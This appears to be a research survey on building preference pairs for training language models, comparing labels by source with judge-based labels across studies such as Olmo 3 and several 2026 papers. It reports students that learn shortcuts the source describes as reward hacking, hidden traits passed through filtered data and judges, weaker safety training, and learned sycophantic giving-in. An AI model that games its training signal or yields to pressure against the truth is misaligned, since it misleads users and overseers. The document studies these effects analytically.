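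The same check shows a limit of the theory. The judged labels for harmlessness agreed with the reward model only 44% of the time at 7B and 46% at 30B. Random errors can't push a judge below 50%, so these judges seem to have had a consistent bias, which the theory doesn't include. The theory also leaves out biased sources, because it describes each response by a single number and so can't represent differences in style. In practice, a stronger contrast between the prompts may also widen the differences in tone and length, so RLCD's rule about similar wording is still needed.

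### Why both theorems can be true

The teachers' errors don't average out over many examples in Geng and colleagues' delta learning theorem, just as errors don't in Curci and colleagues' work. With unlimited data, the student follows *v* exactly, errors included. The student is protected because the errors of randomly drawn teachers are spread thinly over thousands of directions. At 2,000 dimensions, the part of *v* along any one wrong direction is typically about 0.03, compared with 0.28 along θ*.

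Two such teachers would almost never differ sharply in one particular habit, but Curci and colleagues begin with teachers that do. A pair that uses bullet points at rates of 70% and 20% is consistent with the claim about most random pairs, since such a pair would be extremely rare among them. Such pairs may be quite common among real language models, whose habits come from particular training data rather than a random draw.

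Geng and colleagues' inequality also applies to this case. Suppose all of both teachers' errors lie along a single habit, with the stronger teacher leaning one way and the weaker teacher the other. The part of *v* along that habit is then 1.76, more than six times the useful part. If the 80% student already leans the same way as the stronger teacher, even with a cosine of only 0.12, training makes it less accurate from the first step. If it has no such leaning, the first steps still help, but each one strengthens the habit, and the student can improve less before the habit outweighs the gain.

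Neither theorem settles whether a particular pair of models will help a particular student. Curci and colleagues prove that a habit predicts the label, but not that learning the habit harms the student. A student that learns to add a few extra bullet points can still calculate correctly. Geng and colleagues prove that most pairs in a random population help, but this is little evidence about whether a pair of closely related models will.

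A developer can count how often each generator uses a given format in each subject without judging any responses, and can estimate the gap in accuracy from benchmarks. To check whether the stronger generator shares more of the student's mistakes than the weaker one does, the developer needs a set of questions with known answers and all three models' responses to them. This check takes little work compared with training, and it would test an assumption built into the random draw.

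## What models learn besides quality

A student model can learn from any difference between two generators' responses. Developers can measure some of these differences, such as the number of bullet points, but there may be others they didn't think to measure. The largest harm researchers have reported from such differences is in safety training.

### Seven ways to build safety pairs

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of building preference pairs for safety training. The study used two Llama, two Mistral and two Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained first with SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then with DPO on pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests.

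Three of the seven datasets used source labels. The rejected response was always the student's own, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or SafeRLHF's human-preferred responses. In three other datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a set. Those responses came from the student alone, from six models of similar size, or from 11 models including GPT-4o. The seventh dataset kept SafeRLHF's original human-labelled pairs.

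To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained student 100 prompts asking for harmful help, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning that the response got a 5, the most harmful rating.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six students | Range across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF's preferred response over the student's own | 64 | 56.5 | 31–69 |
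| Larger model over the student | 50 | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o over the student | 56 | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| Six similar models, reward model picks | 26 | 28.3 | 3–45 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27 | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| All 11 models, reward model picks | 30 | 22.2 | 4–39 |
| Student's own responses, reward model picks | 16 | 14.3 | 1–29 |

For all six students, attacks succeeded more often with even the best source-labelled dataset than with any of the other four datasets. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 10,000 prompts from a second dataset.

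A rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points. The gap between 56% and 30% for Llama 3.1 is far too large to be chance, and the gap between 30% and 16% is probably real too. For Qwen2 7B, the rates from the 11-model pool and the student's own responses, 30% and 27%, don't clearly differ. But the student's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six students, so the ordering is more certain than most of the individual gaps.

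A second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase, supports only part of that ordering. The source-labelled datasets were still the worst on average, with attack success rates of 77% to 86%, but the 11-model pool (36%) did better than the student's own responses (54%). This measure is cruder because it misses refusals in unusual wording, and a student trained on its own text may well refuse in its own words. Still, the claim that a student's own responses are safest depends on trusting GPT-4o's ratings.

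The choice of pairs seemed to matter much less for general ability. When Wang and colleagues built the same kinds of pairs from 10,000 everyday prompts, each student's average on five benchmarks varied by no more than 2 points across the seven datasets. The unsafe students were trained separately, so these results don't show that they kept their other abilities. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes varied more. One Mistral student scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA after training on pairs that favoured GPT-4o, compared with 47% and 39% after training on the original pairs.

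### Generators or labels?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. But their source-labelled datasets differ from the safest dataset in two ways. Another model wrote the chosen responses, and the two responses in each pair were labelled without being compared.

Comparing datasets that share a labelling method gives a partial answer. When a reward model chose the labels, using responses from all 11 models instead of the student's own raised the average attack rate by 8 points. The rate was another 32 to 34 points higher with the source-labelled datasets. This suggests that the fixed ranking did more damage than the outside responses, which is a worse result for source labels than the paper's conclusion implies. A clean test would have the reward model relabel the same pairs. Wang and colleagues describe such a version for the GPT-4o pairs and the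 larger-model pairs, but give no results for it.

The source labels may also have been wrong or discouraged good behaviour. After SFT on 50,000 safety examples, each student would presumably refuse some harmful requests properly. Even if GPT-4o also refused, the source rule marked the student's refusal as rejected. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, so training could have made the student less likely to refuse at all. Older Alpaca models wrote SafeRLHF's preferred responses, some of which may also be less safe than what the student would have written.

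Wang and colleagues don't report how often the source labels favoured the safer response. Their results table also has no entry for the students before DPO, so the source-labelled pairs may have made the students less safe or merely failed to make them safer. The students date from 2023 and 2024 and had only this one round of SFT. These results don't show whether a current assistant, with far more safety training, would react the same way.

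### Signs of a shortcut

Wang and colleagues argue that the source-labelled pairs offered the students a shortcut. To support this explanation, they compare the GPT-4o pairs with the pairs that a reward model picked from the student's own responses.

At the start of DPO, the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69, because the student and the reference model are identical. With the GPT-4o pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. A loss of 0.01 on a pair means the student's implicit reward gives the labelled order a probability of 99%. With the student's own pairs, the loss stayed fairly high and fell slowly.

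They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier scores a response by adding up weighted features. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all the chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0, but on the student's own pairs, the two sets of scores overlapped.

The fast drop in loss and the linear classifier's success show that the labels were easy to predict, but not why. Both would also occur if every chosen response were a clear refusal and every rejected one a harmful answer, in which case the student would be learning exactly what the developer wanted. The attack rates make this explanation unlikely, because students that had learned to order the pairs almost perfectly still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts on average.

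Pairs can also be too hard for the classifier to separate. Across the six students and seven datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier did moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that a very low classifier score means the pairs carry little information about safety or are labeled inconsistently. For example, no classifier could predict random labels, and a student would learn nothing from them.

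### Predicting the label from style

Wang and colleagues didn't identify the features their students relied on. Curci and colleagues looked for such features in pairs from a larger and a smaller model, and length was the most obvious. The chosen response was longer in 87% of the pairs from two Gemma 2 models, and the median difference was 723 characters. In the judged dataset they used for comparison, the figures were 55% and 64 characters.

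The OLMo 2 pairs had no such imbalance but still trained students poorly, so Curci and colleagues looked for subtler differences. They recorded 11 formatting features, excluding length, in one OLMo 2 pair's responses to school arithmetic problems. The features included bullet points, bold text, numbered lists and several ways of marking the final answer. They trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise chosen responses from these features alone and tested it on unseen prompts.

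Curci and colleagues measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 83% on the OLMo 2 pair and 100% on a second pair, which they included to show how extreme the problem can become. A classifier with no knowledge of arithmetic could therefore recover the label on almost every problem.

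Some of these markers might be part of a correct answer rather than a habit. Curci and colleagues reply that if a prompt demanded a particular marker, both models would tend to use it, so it wouldn't help tell them apart. That argument holds only if both models follow the instruction equally well. A smaller model may leave out a required marker more often, and then the marker would reflect quality.

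Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable subject for this test, because models differ sharply in how they set out a final answer. Curci and colleagues report no corresponding score for the judged data, so it isn't clear how much of the 83% is specific to fixed pairs. They also didn't remove the features and retrain, which they considered impractical for a large dataset whose shortcuts differ between subjects and aren't known in advance.

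Their second piece of evidence comes from the training runs. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the student's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, and the reward margin is the average difference between the two rewards. Across students, generator pairs and learning rates, reward accuracy was about 27 points higher with fixed pairs than with the judged pool, and the margin was also higher. The students therefore fitted the source labels better, although they improved less on benchmarks.

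Curci and colleagues treat this mismatch as reward hacking, where the student raises its training reward without getting better at the task. Their argument assumes that the quality gap within pairs is the same in both datasets, but the datasets contain different responses. A wider gap would make pairs easier to order for legitimate reasons. Judges' labels are also inconsistent, which limits how well any student can predict them. Part of the 27 points would therefore probably appear even without a shortcut.

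A more direct test would measure reward accuracy on pairs of responses from models that the student hadn't trained on. If the student had learned quality, it should still rank the better response higher in many of those pairs. If it had learned to recognise the responses of two particular models, its accuracy should fall towards 50%.

### Traits with no visible trace

Readers can see formatting if they look for it, but a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest with SFT. When they ask the student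 for its favourite animal, it often says cat.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. The original experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

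Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect doesn't require LoRA, although with small datasets the training method decides whether it appears. With 25,800 number sequences, training all of a student's weights led it to name cats 3% of the time, while training only the smallest possible LoRA correction led it to do so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

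#### Owls in preference pairs

Those students trained on single responses, but Feng and colleagues also tested preference pairs. Their experiment follows RLCD's method, with a love of owls in place of harmlessness. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 125,000 questions twice, once with the system prompt "You really love owls." and once with an empty one. The response generated with the owl prompt was always labeled as chosen.

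The researchers dropped any pair that contained a word related to owls or in which Gemini 3.5 Flash found signs of owls in the chosen response. After these and other checks, 106,321 pairs remained. The researchers trained copies of the same model on samples of these pairs with DPO, then asked the trained copies for short stories. Before training, owls appeared in 0.5% of the model's stories.

A random sample of 4,000 pairs barely changed that. Feng and colleagues then scored each pair by how much the owl prompt *s* shifts the model towards the chosen response:

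$$w = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)}$$

The score was also adjusted for length. The 4,000 highest-scoring pairs clearly increased the number of owls in the students' stories, except with the largest LoRA correction. With samples of about 15,000 pairs, high-scoring pairs again had more effect than random ones.

The formula for DPO's ideal student helps to explain why these labels can carry a prompt. Here one model, with and without the owl prompt, supplies both responses, and the same model is also the starting point. The ideal student is then

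$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, s)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, this is exactly π(*y* | *x*, *s*), so the student would answer the training prompts as if the owl prompt were still there. Feng and colleagues used β = 0.04, which raises the ratio to the 25th power, although real training stops far short of this solution. Deleting every mention of owls removes the prompt's most obvious effect but leaves its smaller effects on wording. But the formula applies only to the training prompts and doesn't explain why the preference spreads from ordinary questions to stories.

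The same scoring method can pass a trait to a model through pairs that people labelled. Feng and colleagues took a Stack Exchange dataset, removed the pairs that mentioned owls, and trained a student model on the high-scoring pairs that remained. The student still picked up a preference for owls. The pairs kept their original labels, so the selection alone transmitted the trait. This is also a concern for source-labelled data, because developers often filter it afterwards with another model.

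Raising β, which holds the student closer to its starting point, did not reliably limit such effects on two of the existing datasets. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.16 made the transfer stronger, and raising it again to 0.64 undid some or all of that increase.

#### Transfer between different models

Many source-labelled datasets contain responses from one model family but are used to train a student model from another. Geng and colleagues, for instance, trained Tülu 3 on Qwen responses. The risk to such students depends on whether hidden traits can pass between different base models, and the evidence on this is mixed.

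*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that number sequences did not transfer preferences for any of three animals between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, Qwen students named cats in 2.0% of answers before training on OLMo's sequences and 1.2% afterward. In contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer does not require the teacher and student to share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base language models rather than finished chatbots.

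Feng and colleagues' result falls between the two. They trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, and the Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. Transfer between model families seems possible, but so far it is much weaker than transfer within a family.

Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student built on the same model trained on those answers. In the best version, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A Nemotron student, from another model family, scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers.

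Ordinary prose can carry traits further than numbers do, perhaps because it contains more clues. Feng and colleagues examined a published dataset of answers to everyday instructions, written by a teacher that favoured Catholicism. The dataset's developers had filtered out references to Catholicism, but about one answer in 200 still contained a suggestive word such as "reverence" or "discernment". When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often at the smallest LoRA setting.

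### Judges can pass on traits too

In the owl experiment, the generator had the hidden trait, but in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) gave it to the judge. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as judge. For each sequence, the researchers measured how much the instruction raised its probability under the judge. They then marked the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

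The bias therefore enters through judged labels, and the experiment isn't evidence against source labels. It shows that a student can pick up hidden traits even when a judge compares the responses. The judge gives the student only one bit of information per pair, which is the order of two sequences the student wrote itself.

Magistrali and colleagues trained one student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then asked both to choose a favourite animal from five. With DPO, the two students' preferences for the judge's animal differed by 13.3 points for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas. With SFT on only the chosen sequences, the differences were 1.2, 2.3 and 1.4 points. The cat and lion results suggest that the comparison carries much more of the trait than the chosen text does, but for pandas the difference was the same with both methods.

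In the paper, the effect grew with SFT when the student wrote new sequences and the judge labeled them again, but with DPO it shrank for all three animals in the second round.

The labels in these tests came from the judge's internal probabilities, which most developers don't use, rather than from its stated preferences. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge which of two sequences it preferred, the effect was much weaker and less consistent. When the judge was an ordinary model biased only by its instruction, the student trained on the normal labels usually favored the animal less than the student trained on reversed labels. A judge that had been trained to favor the animal produced mixed results for lions and pandas, and the opposite of the expected effect for cats.

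In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect when the judge scores the student's responses during training. Their students wrote invented words or numbers, and the reward for each text was the probability the judge assigned to it. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, they trained matched students under judges that favoured different animals. In 17 of the 46 settings they could evaluate, the student's preference clearly moved towards the animal its judge favoured. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

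The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the animals the student actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi didn't detect transfer from judges of a different model family. But when they used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies carried over to the students' answers.

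Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller values depending on the animal. These tendencies explained part of the preference. Telling the judges to hate the animal mostly left the number preferences unchanged, so the scores largely reflected the presence of the animal's name in the prompt, not the judge's attitude to it.

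### How well the remedies worked

Developers can try to remove a known shortcut, vary the generators so that no shortcut lasts, or take both responses from the same model. The next table shows the results. The starting point is SafeRLHF's preferred response over the student's own in the first three rows, GPT-4o's response over the student's own in the next two, and the average of five fixed pairs in the last.

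| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average lengths | Attack success, one student | 51% | 49% |
| No stray formatting | Attack success, one student | 51% | 60% |
| Equal relevance within each pair | Attack success, one student | 51% | 53% |
| Eleven generators, reward model picks | Attack success, six students | 54% | 22% |
| Student's own responses, reward model picks | Attack success, six students | 54% | 14% |
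| Nine generators, no judge | Average benchmark gain, four students | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |

Wang and colleagues tried the first three remedies to find the feature behind their safety results. None of the changes is clearly larger than chance on 100 prompts. The result rules out average length alone as the explanation, but two datasets with the same average length can still differ in length on particular kinds of request. Wang and colleagues also applied the controls one at a time, so a student that lost one shortcut could have used another. They didn't report whether the controlled pairs were harder for the classifier to separate.

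The two remedies with a reward model worked best, but they replace source labels with judged ones, so their results aren't evidence that extra generators, or a single generator, would make source labels safe. Only the last remedy in the table keeps the source rule and changes the generators. On average, it closed a little over a quarter of the gap to the judged data, which gained 2.5 points.

Nearly all of that improvement came from the instruction-following test IFEval, where the four students gained an average of 6.6 points with nine generators and 1.5 with fixed pairs. On the other six benchmarks together, they gained 0.1 points with nine generators and 0.2 with fixed pairs. If a shortcut had been holding the students back everywhere, weakening it should have helped on more than one test. Curci and colleagues also used IFEval scores to sort the nine generators into tiers, so the gain may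 instead have come from a clearer difference in instruction following within the new pairs.

Both responses can come from one model and still be labeled by how they were generated. RLCD does this by giving one model two different prompts, and CLAIR comes close by lightly editing the student's draft. This removes most of the differences that come from using two models, but not the side effects of the prompt that makes the responses differ. RLCD's students learned to open with "Thank you", and the owl experiment shows that a prompt can also leave traces that a filter misses.

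The ties that Moya and colleagues proposed, in which only style differs, must be built by hand. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) finds them automatically by checking whether two responses agree on the facts, and uses them to offset the other pairs' push towards a style. By the paper's estimate, the style push left at the start of training is less than 0.5% of the push from one group of pairs alone. The method needs a reliable check of factual agreement, which is easier to get for factual questions than for advice or stories.

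To look for hidden traits in a dataset, a developer can search for the prompt that best explains the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces a method for this called SALVE. It first tunes an input made of numbers instead of words until the unchanged model predicts the dataset as well as possible. It then asks the model to state that input in plain language, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

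On number sequences from teacher models that favored a particular animal, SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best of eight existing methods did so in 7 runs, and the others never did. SALVE could identify the animal even in some datasets that hadn't changed the student model. It also recovered the guiding prompt from preference pairs selected with the scoring method used in the owl experiment. Hu and colleagues ran these tests on deliberately planted traits. A developer could run the same search on pairs labelled by model size, but a single prompt might not describe every difference between the two models.

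## What model builders report

A team building a model for release usually changes the prompts, the generators, the loss and the other training stages all at once, whereas a laboratory study can change one thing at a time. The team's report can show that source labels are compatible with a good model, but it can't show how much the labels contributed unless the team also trained versions without them.

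Developers ranked responses by source well before the delta learning experiments. In 2023 Intel released orca_dpo_pairs, a dataset that marks GPT-4's responses as chosen and those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model as rejected. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta combined human comparisons with labels based on how a response was produced. Annotators chose the better of two responses and could then edit it, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. This label is probably more reliable than one based only on a model's size, because the editor has read the original and is trying to improve it.

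### Pairs for models that reason

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For direct answers, Hugging Face used the Tülu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o had scored. For reasoning, it generated new pairs, with Qwen3 32B always supplying the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. It trained the model on both sets with anchored preference optimization, the family of losses from the CLAIR study.

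Scores rose in mathematics, science, coding and chat, but fell on tests with very long inputs. Hugging Face traced the fall to an earlier training stage, and noted that its preference data also had no examples longer than 24,000 tokens. It recovered the lost performance by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier version, which made up a small share of the average. Hugging Face doesn't report a separate test of the labels, so it's unclear how much the Qwen3 pairs helped.

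*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail. The models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have 7 or 32 billion parameters. The two main versions are Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Instruct, which answers directly.

Think's preference data covers 200,000 prompts and uses the same two Qwen3 models in the same order. The institute used source labels partly because of cost and partly because its judged recipe needs responses from many models, and few open models showed their reasoning at the time. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen responses, for instance to remove mentions of other developers, but left the rejected ones unfiltered because flaws in them might make the contrast more useful.

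They tested the pairs on a development version of the 7B model.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Student after its original SFT | 70.3 |
| Student after more SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered the student's score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised seven scores and lowered three, with the largest gain, 7.5 points, on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. As in the delta learning experiments, responses that hurt a model when it imitated them helped when they were used in comparisons. The student still scored below Qwen3 32B, one of the sources of its training responses, which was 12.9 points ahead before DPO and 10.3 points ahead afterwards.

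Surprisingly, imitating a much stronger model did harm. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 32B's responses were weaker than the student's original SFT data, much of which came from other strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Most of the benefit of DPO lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Before that stage, the model trained with DPO led the one that skipped it by 2.6 points. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning it still led by 2.2 points, with an average of 74.1 against 71.9, although each figure comes from a single run.

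About 6% of Think's preference prompts concerned safety, the area where Wang and colleagues found that source labels did the most damage. Olmo 3 shows no comparable damage. The 7B Think model's safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 during DPO. One possible reason is that Olmo 3's rejected responses came from Qwen3 0.6B, whereas Wang and colleagues rejected the student's own responses, some of which may have been proper refusals. The safety scores of the Instruct models, which also trained on judged pairs, rose by 0.4 points at 7B and fell by 3.2 at 32B.

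### Source labels and judged labels together

Instruct's preference data has about 260,000 pairs of three kinds. The first kind again pairs a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, this time with reasoning turned off. For the second, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. The third consists of 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last reply. Those replies are also labeled by source, with either GPT-4o ranked above GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 32B above Qwen3 0.6B.

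To build the judged set, Ettinger and colleagues first replaced OLMo 2's judge and generators with newer ones, but the resulting data did no better than the old. They suspected that nearly all the new generators were good, which left little difference between the chosen and rejected responses. They therefore included responses from weaker models in every set of responses and used the worst one in each set as the rejected response.

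The table shows how a development version of the 7B model scored after training on each dataset. BigBench-Hard tests reasoning, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | BigBench-Hard | Mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2's judged data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
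| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Source labels only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Source-labelled and judged data | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

On average, the source-labelled data matched the best judged data. The two changes that widened the quality gap accounted for 2 points of the judged data's score, and one of them relied on knowing in advance which models were weak. Both datasets therefore used knowledge of the sources, but only the source-labelled data used it to assign labels.

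Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other, because the combination scored 2.8 points higher than either alone. Much of that lead comes from BigBench-Hard. Without it, the averages are 57.9 for judged data, 58.6 for source-labelled data and 59.5 for both, a lead of about 1 point. The jump on BigBench-Hard is probably not due to chance, since the released 7B model's score rose similarly during DPO, from 51.0 to 69.3. But simply adding the two datasets' separate benefits doesn't easily explain a score far above what either achieved alone.

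The source-labelled data most clearly hurt instruction following. It lowered Instruct's IFEval score by 4.6 points and Think's by 4.5. Adding judged data removed almost all of Instruct's loss, and Think more than recovered during reinforcement learning. In the OLMo 2 1B experiments, Curci and colleagues also found the widest gap between the two kinds of data on IFEval, where judged data raised the score by 7.79 points and fixed pairs lowered it by 0.31 on average.

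The judged data might add something because GPT-4.1 read the responses or because more models wrote them, and these comparisons can't separate the two.

The amount of data and the mix of prompts mattered too. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped rising after about 75,000 to 100,000 source-labelled pairs, while scores on the 2024 AIME kept rising for longer. Adding coding prompts lowered coding scores. Ettinger and colleagues eventually chose among nine hand-made mixes by training on each. A team that reused the Qwen3 rule with other prompts might therefore get quite different results.

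### Length and other trouble in practice

In both kinds of data, chosen responses tended to be longer than rejected ones, and having a judge read the responses hardly reduced the imbalance. In the fifth of Olmo 3's pairs with the largest length differences, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer in the source-labelled data and at least 538 tokens longer in the judged data.

Ettinger and colleagues responded by filtering the chat and multi-turn parts of Instruct's data, keeping only pairs whose responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The trained model became much more concise but lost points on mathematics tests, where long answers help. The team accepted the lower scores because staff who tried the model informally nearly always preferred it to the wordier version. After reinforcement learning, the concise model also scored higher than the wordier one on benchmarks.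 For the 7B model, they attribute this to a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response at that stage, which gave a model that wasted fewer tokens more room to solve the problem.

In slides from July 2026, Geng and Lambert, who both worked on Olmo 3, list several problems, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and a model that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use. The next line reads "Came from length bias", which presumably refers to the hallucination problem. In the slides, they don't explain how length caused it or say which training stage taught the models the wrong names.

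The slides also report that one SFT model scored lower than another but scored far higher after both were trained with DPO. A dataset tested on one starting model may therefore be a poor choice for another, which makes it harder to apply any single team's results elsewhere.

Source labels can also correct faults such as a model misnaming itself or replying in the wrong language. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a family of Hebrew models trained mostly on judged data from Tülu 3, half of it translated. The developers added a few thousand pairs to correct these two faults. In the identity pairs, the chosen response gives the model's real name, and the rejected response is a false alternative written by a language model, such as "You are ChatGPT". After a web search, the model would also start replying in the language of the results. To create the chosen responses for this fault, the developers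 added an instruction to answer in Hebrew or English, then deleted it from the finished pairs.

The labels in these small sets are very likely right, because each pair targets one fault and the better response is easy to produce on purpose. It is less certain that the training fixed the faults, since the published benchmarks for *Dicta-LM 3.0* test neither behaviour.

### A side effect that the benchmarks missed

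Olmo 3's data and intermediate versions are public, so outsiders can check for effects that its developers didn't report. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how easily the 7B Instruct model gives in to pressure. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then had the user object, for example by saying that the model was wrong and should admit the mistake. They measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 such objections.

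The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning didn't lower it again. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model separately on each of the two main parts of the preference data. Training on only the 125,000 source-labelled pairs produced a rate of 35%. Training on only the 125,000 judged pairs, with responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the original increase.

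Reversing the source labels gives the strongest evidence that they caused the increase. With the same responses but Qwen3 0.6B's marked as chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. (That isn't a model anyone would want, since it has learned to prefer the weaker model's answers in general.)

Almost nothing in the data looks like giving in to pressure. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, usually with good reason. But Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the student seems to have learned this difference from responses to unrelated prompts.

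To test that explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from nine Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. They predicted each student's rate from

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

where *s_c* and *s_r* are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. This quantity explained 76% of the variation between students. It is close to what the formula for DPO's ideal student suggests, because that formula also depends on the ratio between the two sources. SFT on the chosen responses caused less than half of DPO's increase, while six related preference losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

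Filtering the data is a poor remedy. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, so the signal is probably spread thinly across the dataset. Measuring both generators before building the pairs would make more sense. A developer who finds that the larger model gives in far more often could choose a different pair of generators or add judged data from a wider pool.

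The problem also occurs outside Olmo 3. Tülu 3's original judged data slightly lowered the rate for its 8B model, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues trained the same model on Qwen3 32B and 0.6B responses to Tülu 3's prompts. It also more than doubled with Olmo 3's mixed dataset, which other builders already reuse. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses it to train models for Wolof, a West African language. Those models could have acquired the same tendency, and checking for it would be easy.

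### Changes in newer recipes

Some builders have kept labeling responses by source but changed where the chosen responses come from. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 model with 1.9 billion parameters from Bilibili, a Chinese video site. For its safety training, they first marked human-written refusals as chosen and the model's own responses as rejected. The model then refused too often and lost other abilities, which they attribute to the model being very unlikely to write the human refusals itself. They then used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals and marked those as chosen, which avoided both problems.

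The choice of generator mattered here even though both versions used source labels. Unfamiliar chosen responses might also explain some of the harm that Wang and colleagues found in safety training.

DPO is becoming less common in the leading published recipes, though some teams still use it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO after SFT, with a separate preference dataset for each of two models. In June 2026, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had both worked on Olmo 3, discussed the decline in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Timbers dated it to the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, after which most leading teams put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning instead.

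Lambert guessed that DPO helped Olmo 3 because the model had learned from other models' text, which left flaws for DPO to fix. If so, a lab that produces more of its SFT data with its own models would have less to gain. Timbers suspected that fashion played a part as well as evidence. He pointed to Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model that kept a traditional stage of training on human preferences and gained a lot from it. Neither explanation has been tested, but both men know the published recipes well.

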